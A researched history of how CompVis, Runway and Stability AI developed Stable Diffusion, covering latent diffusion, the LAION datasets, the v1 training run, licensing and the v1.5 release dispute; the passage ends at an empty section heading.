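# How CompVis, Runway and Stability AI Built Stable Diffusion

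## The research before Stable Diffusion, 2020 to April 2022

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description called a prompt. It came out in August 2022, and people could download it and run it on a home graphics card. Its method, latent diffusion, came from a paper that five researchers published in December 2021 and revised in April 2022. Only two of the four organisations that matter to the model's history had people on that paper.

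### The organisations and the authors

CompVis is Björn Ommer's computer vision research group. Ommer was a professor at Heidelberg University before he moved to LMU Munich, according to his speaker's biography at the conference re:publica. The old name remained in use after the move, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of August 2022 uses the phrase "formerly CompVis lab at Heidelberg University". Runway is a company that builds video and image editing tools on generative models. Stability AI is an English company founded by Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund analyst. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) gives its founding year as 2020, but the High Court of Justice's judgment in a lawsuit brought by the picture agency Getty Images, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), gives its date of incorporation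 as 4 November 2019. LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a non-profit registered in Hamburg that publishes lists of captioned images on the web for others to train models on.

The five authors are Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer, with Rombach and Blattmann credited as equal contributors. Their project page lists Esser under Runway and the other four under LMU Munich and Heidelberg University's IWR institute. None of the five belonged to Stability AI or LAION. Esser had worked with the group before, and in an interview that Runway published after the release, he described four years of work with Rombach and others from CompVis on representing images for synthesis. Runway described the project to the research firm Sacra as a collaboration between "Runway and LMU Munich", which matches the listed affiliations except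 that it omits Heidelberg.

### How diffusion works, and why pixels make it expensive

To a computer, a colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A diffusion model learns to make such grids by learning to repair damaged ones. In training, a program takes a real image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

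$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of image and noise in the mixture $x_t$. The picture is slightly grainy at small $t$ and almost entirely noise near $T$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. The program measures the squared error of the prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with another image.

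Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict which part of it is noise, removes some of that, and repeats. One pass would not be enough, because the best single guess from pure noise is a blurred average of many possible pictures. Each partial removal determines a little more of the picture, which gives the network more information for its next prediction.

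Every pass, in training and in generation, sends the whole grid through a large network, which takes a lot of computing power. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) puts the training time for the strongest pixel-based models of the time at 150 to 1,000 days on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Producing 50,000 samples took about five days on the newer A100. Few university groups could afford that, and the paper gives wider access as a reason for the work. Ommer was still making the argument in *Björn Ommer* (2026), a film from the Munich research centre MCML, in which he said he wanted AI to empower everyone, "not just those with the most computing power".

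They argued that pixel models use much of this computation on detail that hardly anyone would notice. Most of the bits in a digital image record fine texture, and few record what is in the picture and how it fits together. A training loss can give texture less weight, but the network must still compute over every pixel. So they handled the texture with a separate network that needed less computation, and ran diffusion only on what was left.

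### From VQGAN to latent diffusion

The group had already built most of that separate network. In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020), Esser, Rombach and Ommer, all then at Heidelberg, set out to generate images with transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer compares every element of its input with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length, which makes it impractical to feed in every pixel of a large image.

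Their answer was VQGAN, an autoencoder in which one network compresses an image and another rebuilds it. The compressed image is a small grid, and each cell holds an entry from a learned codebook, usually of 1,024 entries. A transformer then learns to predict the entries one after another, much as a language model predicts words. To keep the rebuilt images sharp despite the heavy compression, they trained another network, a discriminator, to tell real image patches from rebuilt ones, and trained the autoencoder to fool it. They usually worked with grids of 16 × 16 entries, the largest they could use when training a transformer of 307 million parameters on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

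The transformer's computing demands determined how much images had to be compressed, and that compression lost detail. Diffusion networks consist mainly of convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods and handle larger grids much better, so Rombach and colleagues could compress less. They measured reconstructions with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images; lower scores are better. A VQGAN that shrank each side of the image 16-fold scored 7.94 with the 1,024-entry codebook, while a new autoencoder that shrank each side 8-fold scored 0.90. Esser told Runway that the step from one project to the next was "really a natural evolution".

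By December 2021, a method called LSGM already ran diffusion on compressed images, but it trained the autoencoder and the diffusion model together, which required balancing faithful reconstruction against good generation. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder first, then kept it fixed while training the diffusion model. On a standard set of celebrity faces, they report an FID of 5.11, against 7.22 for LSGM (lower is better). Training the two separately also meant that one autoencoder could be reused for many diffusion models.

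### The method in full

The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a latent, a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into an image. As in VQGAN, the training loss for this pair is lower when the reconstruction is close to the original on a perceptual measure and when a discriminator classifies it as real. The loss also includes a very light penalty, weighted at about one millionth in one variant, that keeps the latent's values from spreading too widely.

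An image of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. An encoder that shrinks each side 8-fold and keeps four numbers per cell produces a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, a 48-fold reduction. The text-to-image model of April 2022 used the same ratio on smaller images, reducing 256 × 256 pixels to a latent of 32 × 32 × 4. The compression loses some information, and "High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" warns against relying on the method where pixel-level precision matters.

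The denoising network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, works entirely on latents. It is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again, passing detail across between stages of equal size. The prompt $y$ comes in through a text encoder $\tau_\theta$, which turns it into a list of vectors, and a mechanism called cross-attention connects the two:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

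Each location in the U-Net's internal picture has a query, which is a row of $Q$. Each text vector has a key in $K$ and a value in $V$. Learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well every location matches every piece of text. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted mix of values, so a region that is turning into a hat can draw mostly on the vector for "hat". The U-Net repeats this at several levels, each with its own matrices.

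One loss trains the U-Net and the text encoder together:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $x$ is a training image and $y$ is its caption. The noise $\epsilon$ has the same shape as the latent, and each number in it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The step $t$ is chosen at random, and $z_t$ is the image's latent, $\mathcal{E}(x)$, after mixing with the amount of noise set for that step. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained. The double bars with the raised 2 add up the squared differences between the predicted noise and the true noise. The $\mathbb{E}$, which is unrelated to the encoder $\mathcal{E}$, means an average over images, captions, noise and steps. Apart from the caption, this is the ordinary diffusion loss with latents in place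 of pixels.

To make a picture, the program fills a latent with noise, removes the noise step by step using the prompt as a guide, and runs the decoder once at the end.

### What the compression saved

The measured savings in computing were smaller than the 48-fold reduction in array size. The cleanest comparison in Rombach and colleagues' paper is between pixel and latent models with equal parameter counts on inpainting, the filling of gaps in a picture. The latent models, which here shrank each side of the picture only 4-fold, ran at least 2.7 times faster and improved the FID by a factor of at least 1.6.

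How much compute latent diffusion saved over other groups' models depends on the comparison. On ImageNet, one configuration of ADM, OpenAI's pixel-based diffusion model, needed 962 V100-days and reached an FID of 4.59. The revised paper of April 2022 reports a latent model that needed 271 V100-days and reached 3.60. The gap is much narrower with another ADM configuration, which added a separate upscaling model, took 349 V100-days and scored 3.85. On pictures of bedrooms, the latent model used about a quarter of ADM's compute but scored somewhat worse, at 2.95 against 1.90. All the compute figures are based on counting one A100 as 2.2 V100s.

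"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" reports a gap of 38 FID points between a pixel model and a latent model after two million training steps on ImageNet. Each model trained on a single A100, which handled 7 images per step for the pixel model and 64 for the latent model, so the pixel model had seen about a ninth as many images. The gap is a fair measure of what each approach can achieve on one card, but a poor measure of how they compare on equal data.

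### LAION-400M and the text-to-image models

A text-to-image model also needs a very large number of captioned pictures. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, on about 400 million image-caption pairs, but did not release the dataset. LAION's researchers announced an open counterpart, LAION-400M, on 20 August 2021.

*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the LAION team built its dataset. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the short description a page's author can attach to a picture. They removed duplicates, captions under five characters and image files under five kilobytes. Then they used CLIP to score the similarity between each remaining image and its caption, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they had chosen by looking at examples. That left 413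 million pairs. LAION released web addresses, captions and other metadata, and anyone who wanted the pictures had to download them from the original sites. To test the dataset, the team trained a small copy of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, with the Heidelberg group's VQGAN as its image encoder. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LAION's datasets as the most common open substitute for CLIP's training data.

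Rombach and colleagues trained their first text-to-image model, described in the December 2021 version of the paper, on image-caption pairs from LAION. It had 645 million parameters. They refined it on a smaller dataset, Conceptual Captions, and reported an FID of 17.01 on that dataset, against 22.61 and 28.86 for two larger transformer-based models (lower is better). They called the results preliminary and expected a bigger text encoder and cleaner captions to improve them.

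The revision of 13 April 2022 added a model with 1.45 billion parameters, trained on LAION-400M. It scored 12.63 on MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and the revision compared this result with those of the newest competing systems that spring. The earlier score of 17.01 came from a different test, so the drop doesn't measure progress. The larger model also used classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference.

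### What CompVis published

CompVis put source code and trained weights on the code-sharing site GitHub on 21 December 2021, the day after the paper appeared. *Latent Diffusion Models*, an early, undated README from the project, lists nine autoencoders and nine diffusion models, including a text-to-image model "finetuned from LAION". The training code was still listed as "coming soon". The group had built heavily on OpenAI's published diffusion code, which the README credits.

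In April 2022 CompVis added the 1.45-billion-parameter model, which members of the group, including Rombach, had trained. Rombach and colleagues announce it, together with a web demo, in a later README. In the Getty case, the High Court of Justice recorded that both sides accepted that Stability AI had no responsibility for this model. The judge also noted unchallenged evidence from Stability's own technical expert that the paper and the CompVis code supplied the "underlying model architecture" of the first Stable Diffusion.

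By the spring of 2022 the group had a working text-to-image model and had given it away. The model was still small compared with what followed. It natively made pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, and it trained for 390,000 steps of 680 examples each, or about 265 million examples, less than one pass through LAION-400M. Training at a higher resolution would also have left fewer images to train on, since only 67 million of those in LAION-400M measured at least 512 pixels on both sides. Esser told Runway that the group had had "really promising results on our smaller scale" and then faced the question of whether the model would scale up. To find out, the group needed more pictures and far more processors than it had. The processors came from Stability AI's cluster at Amazon, and the pictures came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that LAION announced on 31 March 2022. In a press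 release from LMU Munich, Ommer later credited "this additional computing power and the extra training examples" with making the model one of the most powerful of its kind.

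## Training version 1 in spring and summer 2022

### The agreement behind the compute

CompVis got its processors through an agreement between Robin Rombach and Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder. According to the High Court of Justice, Stability gave Rombach and another CompVis researcher remote access to a cluster of computers that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had made available to the company. The judgment does not name the other researcher or date the agreement, and its account of the arrangement quotes no written contract. It is unclear whether Rombach and Mostaque agreed any written terms, such as who would own the finished model.

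CompVis' *Stable Diffusion*, the README for the model's code, credits "a generous compute donation from Stability AI". Stability paid for the cluster, and the researchers trained the model on it remotely.

In the Getty case, Stability described giving CompVis access to the cluster as a purely speculative investment and argued that there was "no indication that anything came in return for it other than goodwill". It said it aimed to encourage open-source machine learning by offering computing to academic and non-profit researchers. Getty replied that Stability would not have given CompVis access unless it expected the work to be done on its behalf or for its benefit. Stability called no witness to support its account. It did benefit later, when it offered the model through its own website from August and hired Rombach that autumn, but neither event shows that anyone had promised Stability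 a benefit in advance.

In a November 2022 interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque said that Stability's cluster had started with 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors, and that active members of the research communities Stability supported could be granted anything from one A100 to 500. Stability strongly encouraged them to publish what they trained but did not require it. He was describing Stability's general practice several months after the CompVis training, so his account is only a rough guide to what Rombach agreed to.

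How Rombach and Mostaque first made contact is also unclear. Mostaque knew the group's earlier work. In the TWIML AI Podcast's *emad*, a late-2022 interview, he recalled building an image generator for his seven-year-old daughter with OpenAI's CLIP and the Heidelberg group's autoencoder, VQGAN, and then starting to fund open image generation. Björn Ommer told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability "did not even know about this thing when we created it", according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). He can only have meant the latent diffusion method, because version 1 was trained on Stability's cluster from the start. Patrick Esser, in Runway's *The research origins of Stable Diffusion*, goes straight from the question of scaling up to the finished model. Rombach's speaker biography, SIGGRAPH Asia's *Robin Rombach*, mentions only that he scaled the method "in collaboration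 with Stability AI".

### LAION-5B

Stability supported the dataset as well as the training. It admitted in court that around 31 March 2022, when LAION announced LAION-5B, it was donating hosting to LAION on the same AWS cluster. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) names Stability and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, as the project's sponsors. Richard Vencu, a co-author of the paper who had worked for LAION, was involved with Stability's training infrastructure from February 2022, according to the High Court of Justice.

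The LAION team built the new list from Common Crawl in much the same way as LAION-400M, but with far more material. A language detector sorted the captions as English, another language or unclear. Roughly 300 small rented machines then downloaded the pictures in batches of 10,000 links.

The team then filtered the pairs with CLIP, which turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, or vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely these vectors point in the same direction. The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, slightly looser limits than the 0.3 used for LAION-400M. This step removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. Of the 5.85 billion pairs that remained, 2.32 billion had English captions and became the subset LAION-2B-en.

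A high score means only that one CLIP model matched the caption to the picture. Schuhmann and colleagues used a small version, ViT-B/32, because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones when the work began. They expected that a larger one would have given cleaner pairs. They tried to filter out illegal images, though Stability later asserted in court that the original dataset had contained child abuse material. They left other offensive images in and tagged them so that users could decide what to exclude. They tagged about 3% of the images as "not safe for work". They also advised against using the dataset in its existing form for anything except academic research.

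### Scoring pictures for looks

LAION then ranked the English pairs by how attractive the pictures were. *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the model the team trained to predict how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The model simply multiplies each number in the picture's CLIP vector by a learned weight and adds up the results.

LAION trained the first version of its rating model on only 5,000 rated pictures. For the second, the team used 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 rated photographs from the website dpchallenge.com. They tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but kept the simple model because they preferred the pictures it ranked highest. The ranking therefore reflects the tastes of dpchallenge.com users, people who rated AI art and the LAION team.

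About 600 million of the English pairs, roughly a quarter, scored 5 or higher. A minimum score of 6 would have left 12 million. LAION gave the collection to what Schuhmann calls "the CompViz team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser", which trained on the pairs that scored at least 5.

Mostaque gave the TWIML AI Podcast a slightly different account. He said that users of a Discord bot rated pictures from v1.1, and that those ratings were used to filter the training data for later checkpoints. This partly fits Schuhmann's account, because LAION's rating data included some images generated by Stable Diffusion. But the photographs and logos made up more than half of the second version's data, so Mostaque's account leaves out a lot.

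### Downloading the pictures

LAION's lists hold only the addresses of images, so somebody had to download the images before training could begin. The parties in the Getty case called this step "materialisation".

Stability told the High Court of Justice that the process saved a copy of each image in Amazon's storage service on the AWS cluster and loaded temporary copies into the memory of the processors doing the training. The judge thought it might be fair to infer that the training data for version 1 was in Stability's own storage on the cluster. If so, the compute donation included disk space as well as processors.

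LAION supplied a download tool and estimated that ten machines could fetch all of LAION-5B in seven days. It could not promise that the links would keep working, so two groups downloading the same list a few months apart would get somewhat different pictures. The published lists are therefore a close but not exact record of what the model trained on.

### What changed from the April model

Esser told Runway that Stable Diffusion is "really the same model" as the earlier one, with slight changes that were "not too essential". The autoencoder still shrinks each side of an image 8-fold, and the denoising network is still a U-Net that receives the prompt through cross-attention.

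The largest change was in the text encoder. In the April model, it was trained together with the U-Net. For version 1, the developers used OpenAI's pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder and kept its weights fixed. The U-Net still had to learn to use CLIP's output, but no part of the model had to learn language from scratch. According to CompVis, the encoder has 123 million parameters and the U-Net has 860 million. Their total is about a third less than the April model's 1.45 billion.

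CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the technical description published with the weights, credits the idea of a fixed encoder to Imagen, a Google model from May 2022. If the developers took the idea from Imagen, they cannot have started training with a fixed encoder before that month. They had started by 28 June, when Mostaque wrote to Amazon about a "Stable Diffusion Imagen variant we are training".

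### The four checkpoints

The model card lists the training as follows.

| Checkpoint | Continued from | Steps | Images | Captions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | – | 237,000 at 256 × 256 pixels, then 194,000 at 512 × 512 | LAION-2B-en, then LAION-high-resolution | – |
| v1.2 | v1.1 | 515,000 at 512 × 512 | LAION-improved-aesthetics | – |
| v1.3 | v1.2 | 195,000 at 512 × 512 | LAION-improved-aesthetics | 10% |
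| v1.4 | v1.2 | 225,000 at 512 × 512 | LAION-aesthetics v2 5+ | 10% |

The numbering is a little misleading, since v1.4 does not build on v1.3. Both are continuations of v1.2.

Each step used 2,048 images, because each of the 256 processors handled two batches of four before the program updated the weights. If that held throughout, the first stage of v1.1 covered about 485 million examples, a fifth of LAION-2B-en. Starting with small pictures saved computation, because a 256 × 256 image has a quarter as many pixels as a 512 × 512 one, and its latent is smaller in the same proportion. The second stage used 170 million images that measured at least 1,024 pixels on each side, and went through them a little more than twice. Training through v1.4 took 1,171,000 steps and covered about 2.4 billion examples, counting repeats. The April model had trained on about 265 million.

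For v1.2 the developers kept only images that passed three filters. Each image had to have originally measured at least 512 pixels on each side, so that the program would not have to enlarge small pictures and train the model on the resulting blur. It also needed a predicted aesthetic score above 5, and LAION's detector had to rate it less than 50% likely to carry a watermark, such as the logo a picture agency prints across its previews. The card lists no aesthetic or watermark filter for v1.1, so all the later checkpoints inherited weights trained on pictures that had not been filtered for either.

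It is unclear how much the data for v1.3 and v1.4 differed. The model card gives the two datasets different names, as shown in the table, but the CompVis README uses "laion-aesthetics v2 5+" for v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4, and lists the same three filters. If the README is right, v1.4 used much the same recipe as v1.3, with 30,000 more steps.

The last column of the table concerns classifier-free guidance, the technique that exaggerates the effect of a prompt. For v1.3 and v1.4 the developers removed the caption from 10% of the examples, so the U-Net also learned to predict noise without any description. At each step of generation, the program then makes two predictions and combines them:

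$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$ is the noise predicted with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ is the noise predicted with the user's prompt, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the noise estimate the program uses. The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes. With $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger $s$ makes the picture follow the prompt more strongly. The CompVis script sets $s$ to 7.5 by default. Training on blank captions improves $\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$, which matters because the formula multiplies any error in it too.

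The developers did nothing further to remove duplicate images from the training data. CompVis notes in the model card that, as a result, the model memorised to some degree the images that appeared more than once.

### Compute and cost

The model card lists the hardware as 256 A100s and the time as 150,000 hours, which must mean GPU-hours. If every processor ran without a break, training took about 586 hours, or a little over 24 days. The calendar time was probably longer, since large training runs stop for crashes and checks. The 150,000 is also a round number, which the developers entered into a carbon emissions calculator that returned 11,250 kilograms of CO₂. It is unclear from the card whether the hours include failed or experimental runs.

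This figure can be roughly checked against an August 2022 tweet by Mostaque, quoted in Willison (2022), *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. He wrote that "every 36 hours" Stability's next models were using as much compute as Stable Diffusion had used in total. A cluster of 4,000 A100s running for 36 hours gives 144,000 GPU-hours, which is close.

Mostaque also estimated that 150,000 GPU-hours of training would cost $600,000 at market rates, or $4 per hour, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. But Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, gives a figure of around $300,000, which would be $2 per hour over the same number of hours, and attributes it to Mostaque's Twitter account too. A discount from Amazon could explain the gap, but neither report confirms one, and neither figure establishes what Stability actually paid. Both figures also leave out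 salaries and the years of research behind the method.

Even the higher figure was low for the time. Mostaque guessed that OpenAI's competing model, DALL-E 2, had taken about a million A100-hours, though he had no inside knowledge. The price soon fell further, and Clark reports that by May 2023 the company Mosaic had trained a comparable model from scratch for under $50,000.

### Who did the training

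The best evidence points to Rombach and Esser. The model card, which they wrote, names them as the developers. That alone would be weak support, but others with different interests agree. LAION described them as the leaders of the team that received its data. Stability AI announced in August 2022 that the work "has been led by Patrick Esser from Runway and Robin Rombach" of LMU Munich. Mostaque told Weights & Biases that they were the lead authors and had chosen the name Stable Diffusion, while his company provided infrastructure. His statement is the most persuasive because he had good reason to claim more credit for Stability.

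Of the 27 commits in the CompVis repository, Rombach made seven, Andreas Blattmann five and Esser four. So few commits cannot represent months of work, and a commit to the public code does not show who ran the training. The commits do suggest that Blattmann worked on the project beyond the original paper.

Messages from May and June 2022 document the collaboration. The High Court of Justice had chat logs that included Mostaque, Rombach, other CompVis researchers and Stability employees, and it concluded only that by June Stability was discussing the model's training and development with Rombach, Esser and the CompVis team. Mostaque made broader claims in his emails. On 21 June, he wrote to a firm called Chaotic Capital seeking support, and described "our cutting edge open image model" and having "dozens helping with the models". On 28 June, he told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of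 team stability now", although Rombach did not become a Stability employee until the autumn.

In his other email to Amazon that day, Mostaque linked to the code for the model "we are training". The link led to a GitHub account called "pesser", which apparently belonged to Esser, one of the two named developers. Stability announced the model about six weeks later.

Stability's staff contributed some technical work. CompVis credits Katherine Crowson, whom Stability called its lead generative AI developer, with the code for the default sampler, the procedure that removes noise step by step to generate a picture. The sampler is used only after a model has been trained, so the credit doesn't show that she took part in the training. A chat between Stability employees in February 2023 suggested that the company had done more than pay for the cluster, but the judge found it inconclusive about how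 much more.

Runway's part is less clear. Esser worked there, and Runway introduces him as leading research that included "the core model behind Stable Diffusion", so the company evidently regarded the project as part of his job. The CompVis README acknowledges compute from Stability and support from LAION, but it mentions a collaboration with Runway without specifying what the company contributed. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) mentions Stability's servers but not Runway. Esser spoke of working "on a bigger scale in terms of our resources" without explaining whose resources he meant. None of these documents shows Runway supplying processors, data or money for the training of version 1, and the only contribution they show from the company is Esser's work.

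## The release of August 2022 and the dispute over version 1.5

### Planning the launch

By mid-July 2022, version 1 was nearly ready. On 19 July Emad Mostaque sent a contact an update on "our stable diffusion image model" and asked for more funding. On 26 July he set out his plans in a group chat that the High Court of Justice later quoted. He said Stability would make its announcement on 5 August, and "we" would put the model on the GitHub pages of both CompVis and Stability. He added that Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach wanted to use the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose.

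Christoph Schuhmann of LAION asked why they could not release the 512-pixel version right away, since more models were due to follow. Mostaque did not want several checkpoints in circulation before the launch, but wrote that this would be "all good" afterwards.

Most of this plan changed. Stability's GitHub page was not in place when the announcement came on 10 August, and the developers eventually chose a more restrictive licence than Apache. It is unclear who, if anyone, persuaded them not to use Apache.

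On 8 August Schuhmann asked in another chat whether they would announce the model as "a cooperative Stability-EAI-LAION-Compvis effort". EAI is EleutherAI, a group of researchers who build open AI models. Schuhmann left out Runway, although one of the two lead developers worked there. According to the court, nobody in the chat disputed his description. He also suggested making a video with a big influencer to answer controversial questions before people asked them, but Mostaque replied that they didn't need an influencer.

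Later in that chat Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, pointed out that the academic model and Stability's commercial service were both becoming known as Stable Diffusion. If somebody made something horrible by running the open model without safeguards and posted it as the work of Stable Diffusion, Stability would struggle to explain that its own service would have filtered it out. Passos suggested renaming the academic code, but the developers kept the old name. Stability called its website DreamStudio but promoted the model on it as Stable Diffusion.

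### The research release of 10 August

The first release was for researchers only. CompVis put the code on its GitHub page, and Hugging Face hosted the weights for approved applicants. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), just over a thousand researchers received access.

The text Esser removed in a later code change, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, shows that the terms at this stage were strict. The old licence reserved all rights to "the authors", limited the weights to research and prohibited anyone from passing them on without the authors' explicit consent. Researchers could request v1.1, v1.2 and v1.3. In the old README, the developers called the arrangement an experiment in safe publication and promised a more permissive licence that would also take ethics into account, so they had probably given up on Apache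 by then.

Stability AI was already running the model for a much larger group. It reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. The testers could use the model through Stability's service, but they did not receive the weights.

### The public release of 22 August

On or around 22 August, CompVis opened the weights to everyone and added v1.4. People could download the code from CompVis's GitHub page and the weights from its Hugging Face page, or get both through Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library. They could then generate images offline and train the model further on their own pictures.

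Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* links to the CompVis pages and recommends v1.4. It also directs readers to DreamStudio, a website where they could run v1.4 on Stability's computers without downloading anything. Stability also offered version 1 for a limited time through an API, which let other companies' software send requests to the model.

Mostaque told TechCrunch that by mid-October DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images. Stability said in a press release that the open version had been downloaded more than 200,000 times. If these numbers are right, many more people used the model on Stability's website than on their own computers, which may help explain why the public associated it with Stability. The comparison is rough, because people who had downloaded the weights could also share them.

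The download came with a safety classifier, which checked finished images and removed those it classified as explicit. The CompVis script also put an invisible watermark in each image so that others could identify it as machine-made. But these safeguards were separate from the model, and people running the code at home could remove them. Stability noted that users could readily adjust the classifier.

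### What the licence allowed

The developers based the new licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), on the licence for BLOOM, an open language model. It gave anyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model. Companies could sell access to it, and the licensor claimed no rights in the images people made.

The licence differed from Apache mainly in its list of forbidden uses. Users could not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass people, spread false information to harm others, or give medical advice. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same restrictions on the recipient and include a copy of the licence.

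The licence names the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", but not LMU Munich, Runway or Stability. Any of the three could still have counted as a contributor, but the licence requires a contributor to have submitted a "work of authorship" that became part of the model. Processor time is hard to describe as a work of authorship, so Stability's payment for the cluster would probably not have been enough. The copyright notice is also only a claim, and Esser's employer or Stability might have had rights under a contract.

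CompVis allowed commercial use but advised against it without further safety measures. The group wrote in its README that the weights "are research artifacts and should be treated as such". Stability was offering the same v1.4 weights on a commercial platform by the day of the public release.

### Four descriptions of the same project

Stability began its first announcement with "Stability AI and our collaborators". It then credited Esser and Rombach with the leading role, mentioned the earlier work of CompVis and Runway, and thanked LAION, EleutherAI and its own AI team for their support. Stability called the computers "our 4,000 A100 Ezra-1 AI ultracluster", although the training used only a small part of the cluster.

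Twelve days later, Stability gave others less credit in its second announcement. It thanked Hugging Face and CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, and wrote that "we have developed" the safety classifier, but it did not name CompVis, Runway, LAION, Rombach or Esser. Readers who followed the links would have seen the CompVis name, but those who went straight to DreamStudio might not have learned that a university was involved.

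CompVis opens its README by crediting "a collaboration with Stability AI and Runway" and then turns to its own earlier paper. It writes "we were able to train", which presents the training as its own work and Stability AI as a donor.

In its press release of 1 September, LMU Munich put Björn Ommer first, credited the underlying algorithm to his group, and gave Stability a supporting role. It left out Runway and quoted Rombach alone for a sentence that Stability's August announcement had attributed to "Patrick (Runway) and Robin (LMU)". The release named Esser only in the list of the paper's authors, without his employer.

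These accounts are compatible on the main facts. Those that discuss the method trace it to the researchers' earlier work, and CompVis, LMU and Stability all linked the training to Stability's computers. Each organisation gave most space to its own part. Mostaque also credited the researchers publicly that autumn. In September he told The Verge that a research institute was releasing the model, and on 2 November he wrote on Twitter that Stable Diffusion "came from" the CompVis group at LMU. The group displays that post on Ommer Lab's *Stable Diffusion in the Press*.

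### Runway publishes v1.5

In October Runway put a new checkpoint, v1.5, on its own Hugging Face page. By 20 October it had also published a companion model for filling in parts of pictures. That day the user rmyj (2022) suggested a correction to the companion model's page in *Update README.md*.

The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which survives in a copy of Runway's deleted page, gives v1.2 as the starting point. The developers then trained the model for 595,000 steps on 512 × 512 images from "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", with 10% of the captions removed. The CompVis README gives the same recipe for v1.4, but with only 225,000 steps after v1.2.

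Version 1.5 may be a later point in the same training run as v1.3 and v1.4. Stability described v1.4 as v1.3 with "a few extra training steps", and both its step counts and the model card put the two 30,000 steps apart. This suggests that v1.3 and v1.4 are snapshots of one run that began from v1.2. Continuing that run would have produced something like v1.5, but the matching gaps don't prove that the developers did so.

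Stability asked Hugging Face to take v1.5 down. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced the request in *Legal issue(s)* on the model's public discussion page and reported that Stability had called the release "a leak of their IP". Hugging Face knew of no intellectual property agreement between Stability and Runway. It left the model online with a warning while it waited for a formal legal request, and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

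Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, replied in the thread. He described v1.5 as a continuation of the latent diffusion work "that we created and published", and Stable Diffusion as a model developed by Esser of Runway and Rombach of LMU. He wrote that the model had come out under the Open RAIL-M licence and that there had been no breach. He also thanked Stability "for the compute donation to retrain the original model".

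Valenzuela was right about the two lead developers, since Stability had named the same people in August. His "we" was harder to justify, because only one of the paper's five authors was listed under Runway. His thanks for compute could have been for the training of version 1 in general or for the extra steps that produced v1.5, so his reply does not establish whose processors were used to train the new checkpoint.

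Stability did not post a reply under its own name. Its legal team soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face removed the warning and closed the discussion. No reason for the withdrawal appears in the thread. One commenter guessed, plausibly, that Stability had cleared up a misunderstanding about the licence and also wanted to avoid bad press.

### Why Stability had held v1.5 back

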